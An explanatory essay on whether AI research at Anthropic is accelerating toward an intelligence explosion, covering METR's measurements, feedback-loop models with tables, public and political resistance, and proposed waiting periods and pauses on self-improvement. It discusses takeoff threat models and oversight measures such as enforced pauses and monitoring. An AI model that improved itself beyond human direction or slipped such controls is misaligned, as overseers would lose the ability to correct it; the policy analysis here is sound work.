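Anthropic's researchers think no faster than they did in 2024, but the company's models are probably improving much faster. Hiring is unlikely to explain this, because on Cotra's figures Anthropic would have needed at least four times as many researchers, on top of its normal growth. It would probably have needed far more, since large teams lose time to coordination, and Cotra doubts that any number of new employees would have been enough. So the strict claim that machines can improve only as fast as the number and speed of their human designers allow already looks wrong for this kind of work.

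Kwa's calculation gives another reason to reject it. Suppose half of a researcher's job is coding, and each piece of code is useless without a matching amount of human thought and discussion. If coding became instant, the researcher could at most double the time spent on thought and discussion, so there would be no point in writing more than twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers were writing eight times as much by the spring. Some of that code must have been nearly worthless, but three quarters of it would have to be worthless for the useful amount to have only doubled.

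Human speed could still impose a weaker limit. By Amdahl's law, if researchers do the same mix of work as before and AI makes them ten times as productive, at most 10% of that work can still take as long as it used to. If they are 2.5 times as productive, as Kwa guesses, up to 40% can. In their estimates, Cotra and Kwa therefore also disagree about how much of the job still runs at human speed.

The interviews suggest that part might be coming up with ideas. Barlark quotes a researcher who told METR that the work was now limited only by ideas and computing power, and no longer by code. This can be true even though Anthropic says its staff have more ideas than they can pursue, because a researcher with plenty of ideas can still be short of good ones. Choosing between them takes the kind of judgment that Claude still supplies less reliably than code.

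Measurements like AECI may also miss the slowest human work. METR's main conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where a computer can often check the answer. Progress may have sped up less, or not at all, on tasks where people have to judge the results by hand. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could become much better at the narrow skills that speed up AI research without improving as fast at other valuable work.

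A second assessment in late 2027 could help show which side is right. If a fixed part of the research still has to happen at human speed, better agents will bring smaller and smaller gains, and the pace may settle at two or three times the old one. A pace five or ten times the old one, without a matching jump in computing power or staff, would mean the human part had shrunk too.

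## Whether awareness of change speeds change up or slows it down

METR's published finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled may change that pace, because investors, rival companies and governments can react to it. An investor might lend Anthropic money for more chips, while a government might order the company to wait.

When machines change, people notice and respond, and their response affects how the machines change next. This feedback loop is positive if people respond by speeding change up and negative if they slow it down. The loop cannot run faster than people can notice changes and decide how to respond, even at a company that no longer needs people for its research.

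A machine's knowledge of its own design is different from people's awareness of change. Loosemore and Goertzel expected an explosion to start with a machine that understands how it works, but such a machine could improve itself without anyone outside the laboratory hearing about it. People can also respond to changes they don't understand. A pension fund can buy shares in AI companies even if none of its staff know how a language model works.

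The section "Communication as Regeneration" in Good's 1965 paper is about how a receiver rebuilds a signal that noise has distorted. A listener works out which word a sound was and remembers the word instead of the exact sound, because that takes less memory. The title doesn't refer to positive feedback, which radio engineers also called "regeneration".

Elsewhere in the paper, Good came closer to the idea that awareness of change affects its speed. He expected visible progress to attract money, because what people and computers achieved together by about 1980 would "encourage the donation of large grants for further development". But he also thought it might be difficult to raise even £100 million for an ultraintelligent machine "without first building the machine", so a project with nothing to show might never start.

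### Change that feeds on itself

According to the accelerating-change thesis, technological change speeds up because each advance helps people make the next one. Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge are its best-known supporters. Change was faster in the eighteenth century than in prehistory, and it is faster still today, so they expect it to keep accelerating. The thesis is broader than the idea of an intelligence explosion because it doesn't require machines that design machines.

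In a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam described in 1958, the mathematician John von Neumann said that ever faster progress seemed to be approaching a "singularity" in human history. Vinge notes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann seems to have meant normal progress, without superhuman intelligence. Vinge thought normal progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Inventions would then arrive faster than people could put them to use, so human users would set the limit.

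Change can cause further change without anyone being aware of it. Ord describes a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the human population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size. Kremer's explanation was that more people have more ideas, and better technology can support more people. This loop works even when change is too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime. Awareness matters only when seeing or expecting a change leads people to do something they would not otherwise have done.

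Some critics doubt that change is accelerating. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) compared his own life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann was born in 1956 and thought he had seen much less change, apart from computers and reproductive medicine. He attributed the steep rise in productivity since about 1750 to capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labor.

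The comparison depends on which inventions Nordmann counts, as several readers complained in the comments. One replied with a long list of later inventions, from pacemakers to satellite navigation. Nordmann also wrote long before today's AI systems existed. But he was right that rapid progress in one technology is weak evidence of rapid progress in others, since AI can improve faster every year while most of the things people use change no faster than before.

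### A model of the loop

A simple model can illustrate how strong the awareness loop would have to be to cause a takeoff, though its numbers don't come from data.

Suppose machines improve by one unit, and people's response produces a further improvement of g units, where g is the loop gain. People respond to the second improvement as well, which produces a third improvement of g² units, and so on. Each turn of the loop takes time T.

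If g is constant and above 1, the improvements grow exponentially at a rate of ln(g)/T. With g = 1.5, they become 1.5 times as large each year if a turn takes a year, and 1.5¹², or about 130, times as large if a turn takes a month.

| Gain per turn | Size of the improvements after a year, if a turn takes one year | If a turn takes three months | If a turn takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 times | 0.06 times | 0.0002 times |
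| 0.9 | 0.9 times | 0.66 times | 0.28 times |
| 1.1 | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 3.1 times |
| 1.5 | 1.5 times | 5.1 times | 130 times |

If g is between 0 and 1, each improvement is smaller than the last. All of them together add up to

1 + g + g² + g³ + ... = 1/(1 − g)

A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the effect of the first push, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, but in both cases the process then fades. People's excitement about AI could therefore account for most of its progress without causing a takeoff. If people respond by slowing AI down, the gain g is negative. At −0.5, the total is 1/1.5, so machines improve only two thirds as much as they would if nobody had reacted.

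People need time to notice and decide, so T cannot shrink towards zero. With a constant gain, the loop therefore produces at most exponential growth. If the gain kept rising, say from 1.5 to 1.6 and then 1.7 on successive turns, growth would be faster than exponential, but this minimum time would still prevent it from being hyperbolic.

The gain is also hard to keep above 1, because it is the product of the strengths of several links. If models that are 1% better attract 1.5% more money, and 1% more money makes models 0.4% better, the gain is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and an initial 1% improvement eventually grows to 2.5%. The first link weakens as awareness spreads, because investors who already expect AI to transform the economy learn little from another good test result, and they have only so much money. The second weakens if improvements become harder to find.

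Awareness alone is therefore unlikely to cause a takeoff, but it could help start one by attracting funding for the research that enables machines to improve themselves.

### Targets, money and rivals

Moore's law is the best-known case of people keeping a trend going because they knew about it. Nordmann writes that the law predicted the development of chips so well partly because it "has molded that development". The industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums on research to keep up with it.

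A shared schedule is useful in this industry because each new generation of chips needs new machines, chemicals and design software from different companies. A late supplier holds up all the others, and an early one has nobody to sell to. With a road map, each company knows what the others will need and when.

But a target of this kind keeps improvement close to a set pace, because companies that fall behind the schedule have to hurry, while those ahead of it gain little by going faster. The road map helps to explain why the doubling time stayed so steady, but it is no reason to expect a doubling time to shrink. Nordmann doesn't estimate how much slower chips would have improved without it.

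AI companies have targets too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that one was a few years away. Both men help decide what their companies work on, so these forecasts are partly plans. A rival who believes them has a reason to start sooner, and an AI company, unlike a chip supplier, can gain a lot by being early.

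Forecasts also attract money. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote in January that there was so much money to be made with AI, "literally trillions of dollars per year", that powerful people would be tempted to play down its risks. Salvaggio calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. METR's report came out two weeks before Anthropic's initial public offering, which the Associated Press put at about $81 billion. If Anthropic spends the money on chips, investors who expected fast progress will have helped cause it.

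This shows that the loop exists, but not how strong it is. Investors also respond to revenue, and customers pay for a useful product whether or not they think progress is accelerating. The loop can also slow progress. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI had failed to deliver what its researchers had promised. The government then cut funding for the field, which slowed the research that might have ended the disappointment.

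### Resistance

In the 1998 exchange about Vinge's ideas, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that "a simple resistive term" can remove any singularity. He was partly referring to breakdowns and power failures, but he also thought that a small group that raced ahead would anger everyone else while still depending on them for physical necessities.

Whether a resistive term prevents infinite growth depends on how fast it increases. Take the hyperbolic equation dA/dt = A², which reaches infinity at t = 0.5 if A starts at 2. With resistance proportional to A, it becomes

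dA/dt = A² − A

This still reaches infinity, at t = 0.69 instead of 0.5. Resistance that increases faster than the growth itself has a much larger effect:

dA/dt = A² − A³/100

At first the new term reduces growth by only 2%, but growth stops when A reaches 100. So Benford's claim is true of some resistive terms but not others. Ord also expects a damping effect that starts small and later dominates, though he means things like the strain of running a larger and more complicated system.

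Public opposition might increase in this way, since people have more reason to object as machines affect them more. But Benford also thought most people would barely notice that anyone had raced ahead, and they can't oppose a change they haven't noticed.

In 2026 some of the people closest to AI did notice the acceleration and object to it. Quartz described Amodei's position in January as the "uncomfortable thesis" that the prize is too large for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow down. By September he was calling for a slowdown himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer. He told CBS News that this growth was a "warning sign" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth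 of AI*, 2026). His call for a slowdown was negative feedback, since faster progress had prompted it.

Others reacted in the same way. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government and that Altman supported a voluntary slowdown. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei's proposals included outside evaluators inside every AI company and safety standards shared by democratic countries. He thought a proper slowdown would probably need the cooperation of authoritarian countries too.

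Companies that call for a slowdown may not slow down themselves. In early November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that the company was moving about twice as fast as a year before, even as it asked for restraint. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood points out that companies have little financial reason to slow down and that it isn't enough for only some of them to take safety seriously.

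On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states considered 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire, and sided against data centers in nearly every one. The news site Capital B found only one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei sees hostility to data centers mostly as an expression of wider economic worries about AI.

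Few of these voters were trying to stop machines from designing better machines, but they might slow that process anyway. If computing power is the main bottleneck in AI research, a shortage of data center sites could slow the research more than a rule about research would. So far the measures are local, and companies can build elsewhere. Data centers also take a long time to build, so blocking one has little effect on this year's research.

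Governments have also begun to respond. On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. According to his office, he warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI.

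### Speed limits for self-improvement

On the same day, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with proposals for a law. He thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic promised to start with a voluntary wait of 14 days, and to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

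The promise covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so the company can use the new model for safety research during the wait. The table shows how much longer each round of improvement would take if all work on the next model stopped during the wait. Researchers could keep using the previous model for that work, so the real delay would be shorter.

| Length of a round without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
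|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.1 times as long | 1.5 times | 1.75 times |
| 30 days | 1.5 times | 3 times | 4 times |
| 7 days | 3 times | 10 times | 14 times |

A fixed wait hardly affects research at its present speed, when each round takes months, but it would greatly slow an intelligence explosion in which machines completed rounds in days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares AI companies to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he understood Amodei to be suggesting a speed of about 50, but he now thinks the suggestion is closer to 85. Häggström thinks the driver should stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach the capabilities he fears, and six waits of 14 days would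 add only 12 weeks. The proposed law would add about 12 to 18 months, long enough for a government to act.

Investors do not seem to have expected the wait to harm the company much. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but shareholders would probably have worried about a limit that seriously slowed the company.

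Ord lists other possible restrictions, including a limit on how much capability may increase per month, enforced pauses at certain capability levels, and bans on some methods of self-improvement. A monthly limit would control growth more directly than a waiting period, which restricts how often models improve but not by how much. Under a 5% limit, for example, capability could grow only 1.8-fold in a year. But regulators would first have to agree on a scale for measuring capability.

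Ord also mentions rules that keep people in meaningful control, which Narayanan also wants. Such rules would make the human speed limit partly legal, because people would set the pace even where machines could work without them.

Any of these rules would need a definition of what it restricts. Krystal Jackson (2026), in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. The distinction is hard to make at a company where Claude writes most of the code. A new model that fixes a bug in the training software slightly improves the next model, even if nobody would call the fix research. An inspector would also have to find out what a company uses its models for. Scientific American notes that the huge computing infrastructure behind frontier AI makes a slowdown harder to monitor and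 enforce.

### Can people respond in time?

Amodei compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a day to say hello. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time.

The delay begins before any politician acts, because people first have to find out what has happened. Anthropic's acceleration began in late 2025, but METR's independent measurement of it came out about a year later, in November 2026. Amodei, who had access to internal data, called for a slowdown in September but took another 11 weeks to publish detailed proposals.

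The next table shows how far AI could advance during delays of different lengths. The middle column applies if METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, and the last column applies if a takeoff shortens the doubling time to 60 days.

| Delay | Growth if AI doubles every 131 days | Growth if AI doubles every 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 11 weeks, the time between Amodei's two essays | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
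| 1 year | 7 times | 68 times |
| 3 years, for a law | about 330 times | about 310,000 times |

At the present pace, a company that reacts within weeks still faces much the same machines that worried it, while a law that takes three years would apply to very different ones. A government with a fixed response time falls further behind as doubling times shrink, though the largest figures are not forecasts, since something else would probably stop such growth first.

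Acting earlier is also hard because people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem Amodei cites as the Collingridge dilemma. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but it couldn't say what form the danger would take or how best to test for it, so it supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures, their tests and any serious incidents. Amodei now wants compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block dangerous models, and he worries that even the latest official steps are at least a year behind.

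He thinks the evidence became undeniable when Claude Mythos Preview showed how well an AI could find and exploit weaknesses in software. People often respond to what they can see, and a sudden takeoff might give them less to see. Ord warns that if capability jumps further with each release, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Awareness would then do the least to slow change when people most needed it to.

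Chan and colleagues think faster progress could leave governments less prepared and lead to hasty rules that are too broad or that nobody can enforce, but could also spur them to reform. To shorten the time it takes to notice a change, they propose that companies track such things as how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how many of its mistakes people miss. Ord would require companies to report how long each generation of models takes. AI could help by monitoring other AI systems continuously, which people cannot do. These measures would help people notice changes sooner, but a legislature would still need time to debate and vote.

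Governments could get round this by making the slow decision in advance. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount, because people could not agree to a halt quickly enough. An enforced pause at a chosen level of AI capability would work the same way, as long as the company could not waive it. But the pause might come too early or too late, because Ord considers present measures of capability too rough to show whether a process close to the threshold for an explosion will cross it.

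Such rules also have to be in force before they are needed. Anthropic has warned that full self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Its wait is voluntary, Amodei's law is still a proposal, and G20 countries have yet to negotiate Britain's compact.
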